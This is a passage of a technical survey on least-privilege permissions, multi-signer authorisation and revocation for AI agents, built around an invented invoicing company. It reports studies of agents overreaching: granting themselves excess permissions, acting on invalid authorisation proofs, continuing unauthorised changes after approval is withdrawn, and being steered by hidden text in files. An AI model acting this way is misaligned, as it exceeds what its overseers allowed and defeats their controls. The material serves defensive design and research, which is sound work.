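Writing scopes takes a lot of work, so many research designs have a language model do it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) lists low user effort as one of the main aims of these designs, often pursued through plain-language instructions or policies that a model predicts. Low effort was rarely a focus in the five commercial agents it examined, which let users keep changing permissions after the initial setup.

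In *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?*, Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can set the limits themselves. They gave models an instruction and a computer environment, and asked which files the task would need to read, write or execute. Their benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 tasks with human-reviewed permission labels, along with programs that test whether the task can succeed and whether an attack can succeed.

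Leading models often left out permissions that the task needed and, in the same answers, granted others that were unused or sensitive. In the invoice example, suppose the task needs 313 invoices and a model lists 330, of which 300 are correct. It has omitted 13 and added 30. A general instruction to be stricter may remove some of the extra 30, but it will probably also remove some that the task needs. Zabolotnii concludes that authority can't be treated as a single level to raise or lower.

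More reasoning did not fix this. Each model became more consistent in its own way of failing, with some settling on broad, exposed policies and others on tight ones that broke the task. Yan and colleagues got better results by having the model first simulate the task and list everything it might need, then question each entry. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had been too strict, and reduced successful attacks for every model tested.

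Hidden text could also mislead a model that sets permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) addresses this with a separate language model call that receives only the user's request and the list of files in the project, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. Text that an attacker puts inside a file never reaches that call. But the same precaution would also hide the credit note that shows why C needs the October invoice. The paper also notes that a single policy for the task cannot give two agents different authority. If November's close had only one policy, C would get A's permission to change the ledger.

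Removing a permission can also test whether a task needs it. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines the permissions that a project's instruction files request for a coding agent. Its software removes one permission at a time and runs the task in a sandbox without it. If the result still passes its tests, the software marks the permission as unnecessary for that task. This works well for spotting requests unrelated to the task, but it can mislead when two permissions are substitutes. C can find the tax number in either the supplier register or the contract archive, so the test would mark both permissions as unnecessary although C needs one of them.

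Checking each action as it comes up also requires judgement. According to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026), a two-stage classifier from Anthropic reduced permission prompts but missed 17% of a curated set of 52 actions in which agents had overreached.

### A signed maximum that software narrows

Yes-or-no admission can be combined with narrowly scoped permission. A person decides whether agent C may take part and signs a maximum set of permissions for it. Software then issues a narrower grant for each task, and the gate allows only actions that both permit. For example, the finance manager's maximum might let C read any of the 3,600 invoices from the past three months but change none of them.

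| | Plain yes | Signed list of 312 | Signed maximum, narrowed for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record-operations permitted for November's task | 120,000 | 312 | 312 |
| Most that a mistake by the narrowing software could permit | Does not apply | Does not apply | 3,600, all of them reads |
| C needs the October original | C reads it | C waits for a signature | Software can add it |
| C needs an invoice from last year | C reads it | C waits for a signature | C waits for a signature |

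This arrangement handles models' errors better than leaving the whole decision to a model. If the software grants too much, M limits the excess. If it grants too little, the software can widen T without asking a person, as long as the missing permission lies within M.

Widening is the weak point because if C can get any of the 3,600 invoices by asking, a manipulated C will ask, and the narrowing protects nothing. Zhu and Wang's rule that only the user's own message can justify a permission would prevent this, but it would also block access to the October original, because the need for it appears in a supplier's document. It is probably safest to let T grow only through fixed rules based on the company's own records, such as the ledger's link between a credit note and the invoice it corrects.

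The combination has some of the drawbacks of yes-or-no admission. The finance manager signs before she knows what the tasks will be, so M has to be large, in this example more than eleven times what November's task needs. She may also sign a wider maximum than she otherwise would because she expects software to narrow it. And because M is fixed, a person must still approve anything C needs beyond it.

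The combination inherits two problems from scoped permission: data and operations need precise names, and tasks stall when T leaves something out. The auditor has to examine the record of each T as well as the list of certificates. The combination also requires a new decision about what happens when the narrowing software fails. Stopping C is safer. Falling back on M keeps the month-end close moving, but it turns a limit meant for the worst case into the everyday permission.

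These drawbacks seem worth accepting for an agent like C, which can reach sensitive records and reads text written by outsiders. There is still little evidence for the combined design, especially for its human part. Zhu and Wang's threat model assumes that the standing policy is correct, and InterSAGE has no published trials, so neither shows how well a person would choose M.

A yes-or-no decision with an expiry date may be enough for D, because the company cannot narrow what D does inside the currency firm and C's certificate already limits what D receives.

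## Several signers, and what one withdrawal removes

D is harder to admit than C because the decision affects both managers. C calls D while working for either of them. The currency firm can recognise an auditors' query if it repeats an amount and date that A has already sent. If the finance manager admits D for her own invoices, she also makes it harder for the head of audit to keep checks secret. The company therefore has to decide whether her signature alone is enough.

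### When everyone must agree and when one person is enough

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) defines two rules for combining several people's authority. Under all-of authority, an action goes ahead only if every relevant person has authorised it and none has withdrawn, so each has a veto. Besanson's example is a purchase that needs a request from one person, approval from a manager and a release of money by finance. Under any-of authority, one qualified person's authorisation is enough. A hospital might use this rule to let any senior clinician authorise an exception in an emergency.

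In the invented company, the head of audit could keep D out of both managers' workflows under all-of authority, while the finance manager could admit D alone under any-of authority.

SARC has the designer choose a rule for each type of action and defaults to all-of. A designer who wants any-of must declare it and specify who qualifies. Besanson's reason for the default is that a system that silently falls back on any-of will carry out actions that some of the necessary people never authorised. That is slightly circular, because it assumes that the other people were necessary. A better reason is that people notice when a signature is wrongly required much sooner than when one is wrongly skipped. Requiring the head of audit's signature unnecessarily stops the month-end run, and the finance manager complains. But if the software wrongly skips that signature, the run finishes on time and the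 head of audit may never learn that D was involved.

The company still has to work out who is relevant. SARC gives each constraint a list of the people whose authority must be present for it to apply, and an operational constraint typically lists only the person who set it. Suppose the head of audit forbids letting any outside firm learn which invoices the auditors are checking. If the constraint listed only the head of audit, software would apply it to B's calls and ignore it during A's. But D can spot the auditors' queries only by comparing them with what A sent, so the company would have to list both managers.

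Any-of authority can also go wrong if software combines parts of different grants. Merging the two managers' grants to C, for example, would let C read the audit notes while working for A. *Digital Identity for Agentic Systems* (Madhira, 2026), a proposal for portable permissions between companies, rules this out by default. Software evaluates each credential separately and may combine several into a larger grant only if the parties have explicitly agreed how. Any-of should therefore mean that one person's grant is sufficient by itself.

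### Threshold signing

Under a threshold rule, signatures from any k of n named people are enough. Suppose the company adds its data protection officer as a third possible signer for D and requires signatures from two of the three.

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for multiple signers by listing every group of people whose joint signature is enough. Two-of-three has three such groups, one for each pair. The size of the smallest group is the number of signers an attacker must compromise to get a false claim past the gate. With three signers, that number is one under any-of, two under two-of-three and three under all-of. Requiring more signatures also makes the gate less available, because a k-of-n rule works with at most n − k signers absent.

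A threshold also removes each signer's veto. The finance manager and the data protection officer could admit D even if the head of audit objected, although the head of audit is the one whose secrets are at risk. Thresholds work well when all the signers check for the same thing, such as three finance directors who can each judge a payment. They are a poor fit for D because each signer would be protecting a different interest.

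The count of compromised signers holds only if each person controls a separate key. If one member of the IT helpdesk can reset both managers' credentials, an attacker needs only that person. The gate also has to check that:

- the signatures come from different people. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, a design for signed records of human decisions, *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), counts each person once and rejects duplicates;
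- everyone signed the same text. If the finance manager's version lets D receive the amount and date, and the head of audit's allows only the amount, the company has two certificates with one signature each.

*Agent Accountability* (Mih, Sato and colleagues, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft on approvals of single actions, requires both checks. If the rule sets an order of signing, the software must check that too. It must refuse the action if a required signer is missing. The draft also distinguishes "verified" from "accepted". The currency firm could verify that two keys signed a document without having any reason to believe their holders speak for the company.

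Software can store the signatures as a list or combine them cryptographically into one. *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) uses a list for cases where a manufacturer, a customer and a regulator must all approve software for a robot. A combined signature is more compact, but the signers have to create keys and sign through a shared procedure. A batch of 1,000 packages took 2.46 times as long with three signatures to check instead of one. The extra time matters little for a certificate because waiting for people to respond may take longer than the cryptography, as *AuthGuard-R* (2026) points out. A list is better for accountability because it names who signed, which a combined signature generally does not. Dalugoda's original design for delegation records has several people authorise a task one after another and leaves simultaneous k-of-n signing to a later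 version.

The gate has to count the signatures, because an agent may try to act without enough of them. When Zhu, Chen and colleagues gave four language models requests with invalid proof of authorisation, two of the models still asked to carry out the protected action in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials. The other two did so in under 1%. The gate blocked every attempt, as they had designed it to.

Valid signatures can still support a false claim. In another test, software gave a model proofs signed by compromised signers. No false claim passed when there were fewer compromised signers than the gate required, and every false claim passed when there were enough. Zhu and colleagues ran this test on one model, after excluding others that behaved differently in a pilot, so it confirms little beyond how the gate works. They also found that stricter rules may keep a model from acting on true claims.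 Under two-of-three signing, Claude Sonnet 5 took the protected action in only 0.8% of the cases where the claim was true.

### Who signs when C calls D

The company's managers can decide what C may send to D, but they cannot control D. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, treats this loss of control as the main change when agents from several organisations work together. Under shared rules, each organisation can no longer act alone on the whole system, and failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can address.

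Reece (2026), in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, lists ten requirements for any solution without proposing one. Reece's document is an individual Internet-Draft with no official standing. Applied to C's call to D, its main demands are these:

- The currency firm can verify that each step in the chain passed on no more authority than the step before.
- It can do so without a special agreement for this interaction, and without contacting the company at the moment of the call.
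- Nobody else can use a credential stolen from C.
- The currency firm can tell on whose behalf C is acting and confirm that no agent along the way has changed this.
- A withdrawal can reach the currency firm, which refuses requests if its information on withdrawals is too old.

Some of these demands conflict. If the currency firm does not contact the company at each call, it may act on authority that somebody has just withdrawn. Reece also concedes that technology cannot remove the first act of trust, in which somebody establishes that a key really belongs to the company. That only needs to happen once for each partner.

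The demand that C disclose whom it acts for is a problem for the head of audit. If C names the head of audit to the currency firm, the firm can identify the auditors' queries without matching amounts and dates. Reece's definition allows an organisation to be the accountable party, so the company could name itself for every call and record the responsible manager only in its own files. The currency firm could not then apply different rules to the two managers, but it probably has no need to.

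Reece's last requirement covers actions that a person must decide on at the time. Suppose the finance manager lets D buy historical exchange rates at the company's expense, but only if a person approves each purchase. C must not be able to drop that condition when it passes the task on. Each approval must cover the exact purchase and work only once, and a service that does not recognise the condition must refuse the request.

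Two projects have reported how far they meet this requirement. Both can tie an approval to one exact action, but neither yet carries the condition along the chain of delegation. Reece claims an implementation that exercises all ten requirements but has not published the details. *A Layered Requirements Mapping for Cross-Organization Agent Delegation* (Rampalli, 2026), a related draft, compares a two-layer design with the nine requirements in an earlier version of Reece's list. One layer records each step of delegation, and the other records a named human's authorisation.

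Madhira would avoid most of this by not passing authority between companies. In that proposal, the company authorises C to call D, the currency firm authorises D to do conversions, and D never holds any of the company's authority. Madhira argues that a signed chain can show where authority came from, but not who controlled the machine that used it or what safeguards were in place. If authority passes between firms, a break-in at one can also expose the other.

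When an outcome depends on several independent parties, Madhira's default is all-of, meaning every party must agree. For example, an insurer might pay a claim only if an adjuster's agent has authority to settle up to $5,000 and a fraud-screening agent confirms that the claim is eligible for automatic settlement. Neither agent gets its authority from the other. The insurer checks each credential separately and requires both.

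This suits currency conversion better than Reece's chain. D receives three facts and returns a number, so it needs no rights over the company's ledger. Both managers would sign to let C send those facts, and somebody at the currency firm would sign for D. But if D bought exchange rates at the company's expense, it would be using the company's authority. The company could give D a separate, narrow credential for those purchases, or have C buy the rates and send them to D.

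### VERA's rule for withdrawing one grant

Suppose the company nevertheless lets authority pass from C to D, and the finance manager withdraws A's certificate for calling C because it turned out to be too broad. Someone now has to work out which agents should stop.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule for any-of authority. In the delegation graph for this example, one arrow runs from the finance manager to A and another from the head of audit to B. Further arrows run from A to C, from B to C and from C to D. Call the graph G and the withdrawn grant e. Let reach(G) be every agent that can be reached from one of the two managers by following arrows. Withdrawing e should then remove the authority of

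reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

where the backslash means "without". This is the set of agents that had authority before the withdrawal and have none after it. An agent is in the set exactly when every chain of authority leading to it used e.

For the grant from A to C, the calculation is as follows.

1. Before the withdrawal, the arrows lead to A, B, C and D.
2. Without the arrow from A to C, they still lead to A and B. They also lead to C through B, and from C to D.
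3. Taking the second set away from the first leaves nothing, so no agent stops.

A can no longer call C, but the audit continues. Many systems would instead revoke everything downstream of the withdrawn grant, which would stop C and D and halt the audit. That is a mistake under any-of authority, because the head of audit did not withdraw anything.

Under all-of authority, C may run only with both managers' consent, so C should stop if either manager withdraws. D should stop too, because its only authority comes through C.

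| Grant withdrawn | Should stop under any-of | Should stop under all-of | Stopped by downstream revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | Nobody | C and D | C and D |
| B to C | Nobody | C and D | C and D |
| Both of these | C and D | C and D | C and D |
| C to D | D | D | D |

Software therefore cannot tell from the graph alone what to stop. The company must also have recorded which rule the signers meant. Liu and colleagues say their formula covers any-of authority and that all-of and k-of-n rules need different formulas.

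The company would also have to run the calculation separately for each permission. Suppose A's grant lets C read ledger entries and B's lets C read only the audit notes. After A's grant is withdrawn, C keeps its access to the notes but should lose access to the ledger, because no remaining chain allows it. A graph that recorded only which agents may call which would not show this difference.

Madhira requires the withdrawal of one credential to invalidate every credential derived from it. This can be compatible with VERA's warning against downstream revocation, because Madhira's rule is about credentials and VERA's is about agents. If C holds one credential from A and another from B, and gives D a separate credential under each, then cancelling everything derived from A's credential leaves B's chain intact. If the software instead keeps a single record for C and cancels that, it wrongly breaks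 B's chain too. Running a separate copy of C for each task, with its own credentials, would make the simpler rule safe here, but there would be more credentials to manage.

### Withdrawing two grants at once

Suppose the company discovers a flaw in C, and both managers withdraw their grants on the same afternoon. A system that handles each request separately, using that morning's graph, finds that C still has B's grant when it considers A's withdrawal, and still has A's grant when it considers B's. Each calculation gives an empty set, and so do the two results combined. C and D keep running although nobody authorises them any more.

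The correct calculation removes both arrows before it looks for surviving chains:

reach(G) \ reach(G \ {A→C, B→C}) = {C, D}.

A system could also process the withdrawals one at a time if it updated the graph after each one. Removing A's grant would stop no agents, and then removing B's from the updated graph would stop C and D.

To test how often the shortcut fails, Liu and colleagues generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents each and sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants leading to shared agents. On average, combining the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. It missed an average of 0.24 agents per case and at most five. Random graphs don't show how often a company would have this problem, but companies are likely to withdraw several grants together just after a break-in or a stolen key, when a missed agent does the most harm.

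### When a withdrawal stops at the company's border

Suppose the head of audit has stopped using C, so the only remaining chain runs from the finance manager through A and C to D. If the finance manager withdraws A's grant to C, both C and D should stop. Software that searches only the company's register will find C but miss D, which is listed at the currency firm. D could then keep buying exchange rates at the company's expense if C had authorised it to do so.

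Much existing software works this way. For example, an OAuth token is withdrawn at the server that issued it. Liu and colleagues know of no existing mechanism that works out which agents across several organisations should lose authority when one grant is withdrawn.

Their prototype would send the currency firm evidence it can check itself. The organisation that runs the granting agent signs each grant, and the organisation that runs the receiving agent signs an updated list of all the grants that agent has accepted. Without the second signature, somebody could make C look cut off by leaving out B's grant. A withdrawal notice then contains an intact chain for each agent that keeps its authority and the complete signed list for each agent that loses it. The prototype also compares the notice with a signed list of every authorised agent, so nobody can leave an agent out unnoticed. The software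 rejected all 40 attempts to forge a result by hiding a surviving grant.

This works only if the currency firm knows the company's public key, signs D's list of grants and acts on the notice. The evidence may also reveal more to the firm than the company wants. In VERA's tests, the evidence was about two-thirds the size of the complete signed graph. If C survived a withdrawal because of B, the notice would include the chain from the head of audit through B to C, showing the currency firm that the auditors use the same tax checker. Liu and colleagues measure how much the evidence discloses but do not solve this problem.

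### What VERA's replays found

The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building agent workflows. Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, producing 500 records of which agent called which. They converted the records into signed grants and replayed withdrawals against them.

Thirteen of the 25 combinations included an agent with more than one source of authority, as C has, and eight shared an agent across organisations or separately run systems. In each of 320 replayed withdrawals that left a shared agent with another source of authority, VERA's rule kept the agent running and downstream revocation wrongly stopped it. Over a larger set of 1,960 withdrawals, revocation confined to one organisation gave the right answer 49% of the time. It missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the right answer included an agent outside that organisation.

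The 320 successes are weaker evidence than they look. Liu and colleagues selected cases in which the agent had another source of authority, and VERA's rule by definition keeps such an agent running. The result shows that the software applies the rule correctly, but not that companies want it. The repeated runs were also deterministic, so the 320 cases probably come from 16 different withdrawals, each repeated 20 times.

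The counts of 13 and eight are more informative, because they suggest that shared agents are common enough for the choice of rule to matter. But Liu and colleagues designed the workflows, and 18 of the 25 were variations on customer support. They also extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 applications by other developers, and 31 of these graphs had a step that could be reached from several others. This gives the counts some outside support, although an arrow in such a graph is not the same as a grant of authority. All the withdrawals were replays under controlled conditions, and there is no field data on companies withdrawing real permissions.

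VERA also leaves the delivery of withdrawals out of scope. Its guarantee covers only withdrawals a firm has received, so the currency firm will keep treating D as authorised until the notice arrives.

### Mixed rules and unfinished work

Real arrangements may mix all-of and any-of. Suppose D may run if the currency firm's compliance officer agrees and at least one of the two managers does. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, write such rules as a list of the smallest groups whose combined authority is enough. With F for the finance manager, H for the head of audit and X for the compliance officer, the list for D is

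{F, X}, {H, X}.

When somebody withdraws, software removes every group that includes them. If F withdraws, {H, X} remains and D keeps its authority. If X withdraws, no group remains and D loses its authority. The same notation covers the simpler rules. All-of for the two managers is the single group {F, H}, any-of is the two groups {F} and {H}, and two-of-three is the three possible pairs.

In Zhu and Wang's design, each piece of work also carries a record of the group it relies on. VERA's rule can show that C and D remain authorised, but not which of their unfinished jobs should continue. Suppose A asked C to convert 40 invoices for the month-end close, and the job is waiting in D's queue under {F, X} when the finance manager withdraws. D still has authority under {H, X}. If the software let D carry on, D would use the head of audit's authority to complete a job that relied on the finance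 manager's.

The paper's design therefore requires an explicit transfer. The software checks whether the remaining group would authorise this particular job. If so, it issues a single-use receipt and leaves the operation and its intended effect unchanged. Otherwise the job has to stop. The design produced the expected result in all 17 of the paper's test cases, but these were small constructed scenarios that used no outside services.

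The head of audit has no reason to authorise conversions for the month-end close, so the 40 invoices should stay unconverted even though C and D are both still allowed to run.

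## Keeping a certificate valid while agents run and change

D can still convert the 40 invoices after the decision to leave them unconverted. Every gate concerned has to receive the finance manager's withdrawal, and somebody has to deal with the jobs that C and D have already started. A certificate can also lose its meaning without anybody withdrawing it, because the company may change C until it is no longer the program she assessed.

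### How long a withdrawn agent can keep acting

Certificate 417 requires a check of the company's register before each call. Many systems check less often. For example, an authorisation server might check the certificate once and then issue C a token that the ledger accepts until the token expires. Suppose C makes two ledger calls a second during an eight-hour month-end run, and the finance manager withdraws the certificate partway through.

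| Method | Most calls C can make after the withdrawal | Checks or messages during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token | 7,200 | 8 |
| 5-minute token | 600 | 96 |
| 1-minute token | 120 | 480 |
| Token for 50 calls | 50 | 1,152 |
| Status list, downloaded every 5 minutes | 600 | 96, shared by all agents behind the gate |
| Pushed notice that takes 2 seconds | 4, or no limit before the certificate expires if the notice is lost | 1 |
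| Fresh check at each call | Only calls that have already passed the check | 57,600 |

These are worst cases. If the manager withdraws authorisation at a random moment, C's token has half its lifetime left on average. Replacing hour-long tokens with one-minute tokens is worth the 472 extra checks, because it cuts the worst case from 7,200 calls to 120. Checking at every call would take 120 times as many checks as one-minute tokens. With 50 agents as busy as C, the register would then have to answer 100 queries a second, and every agent would stop whenever the register was unavailable.

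Token lifetimes can add up along a chain. If C's five-minute token has one second left when C uses it to obtain a five-minute token for D, D can act for almost ten minutes after the withdrawal. The server can prevent this by making D's token expire no later than C's.

A status list is a signed list of withdrawn certificates that the gate downloads at intervals and checks locally. One download covers every agent, and whoever runs the register does not see which certificate the gate looked up. The head of audit would value that privacy if an outside firm ran the register.

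*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the worst-case number of calls after a timed token is withdrawn as the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. In a simulation at 100 calls per time step, a token lasting 60 steps allowed 6,000 calls after withdrawal. Checks on use allowed 2,400, pushed notices allowed 500, and a limit of 50 calls allowed 50. These results follow from the formulas and the delays Parakhin chose, so the simulation adds little to the arithmetic. A gate that held every call until it had checked the current register would let through far fewer than 2,400.

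Of these bounds, only the limit on calls does not grow with the agent's speed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommended such limits in 2025 for the same reason. But an idle C could keep its 50 calls for weeks, and one call may be enough to do damage. Each agent in a chain also has its own limit. It makes sense to combine a call limit with an expiry time, as SAGA's tokens do.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a token with a fixed lifetime may outlast its task, or expire partway through and force a renewal that does not reconsider why C needed access. They also propose that the gate check the state of the workflow, since a call that is valid as a task's first step may not be valid as its fiftieth.

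Withdrawing a token is hardest when the receiver checks it without contacting anyone. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls this extremely hard or even impossible. It suggests using tokens that last about five minutes, checking tokens online, or checking every parent token in the chain, but each remedy adds delay. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes withdrawal down a chain of tokens that are checked offline as "largely unsolved".

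Another option is to make authority expire by default. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes "heartbeat" credentials, which lapse unless the parent agent regularly proves that it is still active. If A stops, C's credential soon lapses without anyone notifying C. A network fault between A and C has the same effect, so the company would occasionally lose good work.

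### When a stored notice changes nothing

A pushed notice seems to offer the best trade-off in the table, provided it reaches the gate. The sender usually counts it as delivered once a receiving program acknowledges it, but that program may not be the gate.

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, split a withdrawal into six stages:

1. The issuer records it.
2. A sender queues the notice.
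3. A receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver checks and stores it.
5. Every gateway starts refusing calls.
6. No forbidden change takes place during a set period.

Their main experiment used eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice, but the researchers had cut one receiver's link to its gateways. They sent 225 calls that should all have failed. The four disconnected gateways let through all 112 calls that reached them, and each call changed a real file or database record. The other 113 calls failed. When the link worked, the gateways blocked every call.

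The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a separate set of machines. The share of calls that got through, 49.78%, comes from how the researchers divided the calls between gateways, so it does not estimate how often withdrawals fail. The result does show that a withdrawal can be "delivered" and "stored" and still fail completely at some gates.

Liu and colleagues also let an agent choose its own calls. It worked on ten tasks twice under each condition, and any withdrawal came after its first call. When the gateways enforced the withdrawal, the agent made 31 further calls, all of which failed. When the notice stopped at the receiver, it made 344, which all got through and caused 145 changes. The two totals are not directly comparable, because a refusal changes what an agent tries next. The agent completed only four of the 60 test runs, which included runs without a withdrawal.

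A backup channel may not help. In another test, the researchers had a receiver ask the sender for outstanding notices instead of waiting for them, and this worked for a new notice. But once a receiver acknowledges a pushed notice, the sender no longer lists it as outstanding, so asking again would not recover it. Repair therefore has to start when a confirmation is missing at the gate.

In a model of 1,000 gateways where 20% did not receive notices, adding an independent repair route reduced wrongly allowed calls to 0.9 per gateway, compared with about 50 when gateways regularly read a shared log. When 50% did not receive notices, the repair route kept wrongly allowed calls to 1.7 per gateway, but it needed 9.5 messages per gateway, more than the limit of 8.1 that the researchers had set in advance.

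The register should therefore not show certificate 417 as withdrawn everywhere until each gate has confirmed it, but a confirmation does not show what the gate allowed earlier. In eight constructed cases, only one withdrawal was complete. A rule that relied on gateways' confirmations wrongly declared five others complete, and a rule that relied on storage alone got seven cases wrong. Liu and colleagues' full test made no errors, but it covers only the gateways and calls on its list. A gate that has lost its connection cannot receive messages, so it should start refusing calls by itself after a set time.

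### Jobs that outlive the withdrawal

Suppose every gate now refuses new calls from C. The conversion job in D's queue may still run, because D accepted it while the certificate was valid. Zhu and Wang, in their paper on revocation, explain why the usual signs that work has stopped are not enough:

- If D acknowledges a cancellation, it has agreed to try to stop the task. Both MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request.
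- If C's process exits, that copy of C has stopped, but scheduled jobs, retries and helpers elsewhere may continue.
- If the server revokes C's token, nobody can use that token, but credentials derived from it and work already accepted may survive.
- If C's outgoing queue and D's incoming queue are both empty, a message may still be travelling between them.

Their remedy is a fence at the service that would make the change. After the finance manager withdraws, the company stops issuing authority that relies on her. D's service then rejects any remaining job that relies on her, however the job got there. The two firms compare what C sent with what D received, to account for messages in transit.

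An action scheduled earlier still took effect in two test runs that relied on cancellation alone and in one that stopped new authority without a fence. Runs with both measures rejected the late action, even after a restart or when an old process resumed. These constructed tests show how the failure occurs but don't measure its frequency.

The software reports that the withdrawn authority can cause no further changes, that it still can, or that this is unknown. A timeout never counts as success. If the currency firm offers no fence and will not report on its queue, the company has to accept "unknown" as the answer.

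Stored results need a separate decision. C may have saved exchange rates, and A may hold tax reports from C that it has not yet posted. If the manager withdrew the certificate because it was too broad, those reports are probably fine. If she withdrew it because C had a flaw, somebody should check the reports before A posts them. Withdrawing the certificate cannot recover the amounts and dates that D has already received.

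### Lost replies and second attempts

An action can also be halfway through when the withdrawal arrives. Suppose C submits a £40 order for historical exchange rates just before the manager withdraws its authority to buy them. No reply comes, so nobody at the company can tell whether the purchase went through. If C orders again, the company may pay twice under one approval.

*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) defines when a withdrawal is too late to stop an order. For providers that process requests separately from the company's own database, the cutoff is the moment the system durably records the request as submitted. A withdrawal after that prevents further orders but does not cancel this one.

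While the outcome is unknown, their system counts the £40 as spent and does not issue a replacement order. It first checks the outcome with the provider. A replacement can go ahead only if the provider confirms that the original order had no effect and that it will reject that order if it arrives late. Otherwise, the order stays unresolved.

Tong and colleagues tested this with Stripe, a payments company, in its test mode. In each of 30 trials, Stripe cancelled the first payment, refused a later attempt to confirm it and completed one replacement. In another 30, a confirmation and a cancellation overlapped. The cancellation took effect first every time, so no charge was made, and the trials did not test what happens when the confirmation takes effect first. The approach also depends on the provider keeping a reliable record of cancelled requests, which the currency firm may not do.

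### Checking permission as the change happens

Even if the gate checks the certificate before each call and finds it valid, the manager may withdraw it just before the ledger records C's change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls the remedy commit-time authorisation. The service that makes a change permanent has to check authority in the same indivisible step, so that no withdrawal can fall between the check and the change.

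That check needs one complete justification for the exact change. The approval must be live, the facts behind it must still hold, and any earlier steps it depends on must be finished. The request must match what the person approved, and its route must still be open.

All of these have to belong to the same approval. Suppose the finance manager approves a correction to an invoice when the ledger holds version 7. The invoice changes, she approves the correction again for version 8, and an hour later she withdraws that second approval. The approval for version 7 is still live. If software checks separately for a live approval and for an approval that names the current version, it finds both, although nobody now approves changing version 8.

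Santos-Grueiro tested whether language models notice such changes by themselves. Five models worked through 18 tasks, under instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions it depended on still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The figures show how often a model completed the task with an unauthorised change when no gate stopped it.

| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
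|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider's filter blocked the rest. In some of the runs without a signal, the model had no way to detect the change, so the first column partly reflects the set-up. More worryingly, the last column shows that GPT used the status tool after the change in 34 of its 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12. Telling an agent about a withdrawal is clearly worthwhile, but only a check outside the agent can reliably enforce it.

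In a coding test, GPT, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and then tried to publish their work after their approval to do so had been revoked. The release service published all 12 of these changes when it checked only that the files were unchanged, but none when it also checked the approval. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the agents published to a separately approved test site, as their instructions allowed. A refusal does not have to end the task if the company has provided an authorised alternative.

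The check is harder when one system holds the approval and another makes the change. The register could give the ledger a single-use reservation for one exact correction, which the ledger uses up when it makes the change. If the manager withdraws approval after the register issues the reservation, the reservation still works until it expires, so the gap is shorter but not closed. Very short reservations fail more often because they can expire before the change finishes. In tests with 16 simultaneous workers on two machines, where no two workers needed the same record, 96.75% of the changes finished within 100 milliseconds and all of them within 300.

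### When the agent itself has changed

Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 published security advisories about agent products, 13 of them for one product, OpenClaw. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after something changed. For example, a person approved a script, somebody rewrote it, and OpenClaw ran the new version under the old approval.

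*Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the equivalent problem in tools the "tool update gap". It proposes tying the permission to a fingerprint of the exact code reviewed, including its dependencies, so that any update requires a new review before the tool runs. Certificate 417 applies the same idea to all of C.

An exact fingerprint can be too strict, because correcting a spelling mistake in C's instructions would halt the month-end close. It can also be too loose, because it covers only what the company can read. If C uses a model on a provider's servers, the provider could replace the model without changing its name. C may also save notes from one run to use in the next. Including those notes would change the fingerprint after almost every run, but leaving them out could let a supplier's hidden text become one of C's lasting rules without affecting the certificate.

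*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a change that calls for a new assessment from one that alters what the agent may do. To tell which kind of change an edit is, the company has to compare C's permissions before and after the new assessment rather than rely on the size of the edit.

### A list of permitted changes and a ceiling on effects

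In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) use the term authorisation continuity for the question of when a permission remains valid after the agent or its circumstances have changed. In their model, the person who grants permission fixes two limits at the start. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change the permission survives. The effect ceiling, B, contains every effect the agent may ever have under that permission.

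Software then decides how much of B the agent may use at a given moment. If it proposes the set P_t^prop at time t, the gate allows only

P_t = P_t^prop ∩ B.

B works like the signed maximum that software narrows for each task. If B only lets C read invoices and the software proposes letting C correct their tax codes too, the gate removes the permission to correct them. Only a new grant from the finance manager can raise B.

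The gate applies the envelope separately from B. If a switch to another model provider falls outside the envelope, the gate suspends the permission, even if C's effects would stay within B. If an update is within the envelope but the software then proposes more than B allows, the gate trims the proposal and C continues.

Within B, the software can always narrow C's authority, but it needs evidence to widen it. If C can produce that evidence itself, for instance by passing tests, the narrowing again gives no protection against a manipulated C. A tighter guarantee requires evidence that C cannot produce, such as an independent audit or a person's signature. Zhang and Zhang therefore object to schemes that give agents more and more autonomy for good performance, unless a fixed limit caps the highest level of autonomy.

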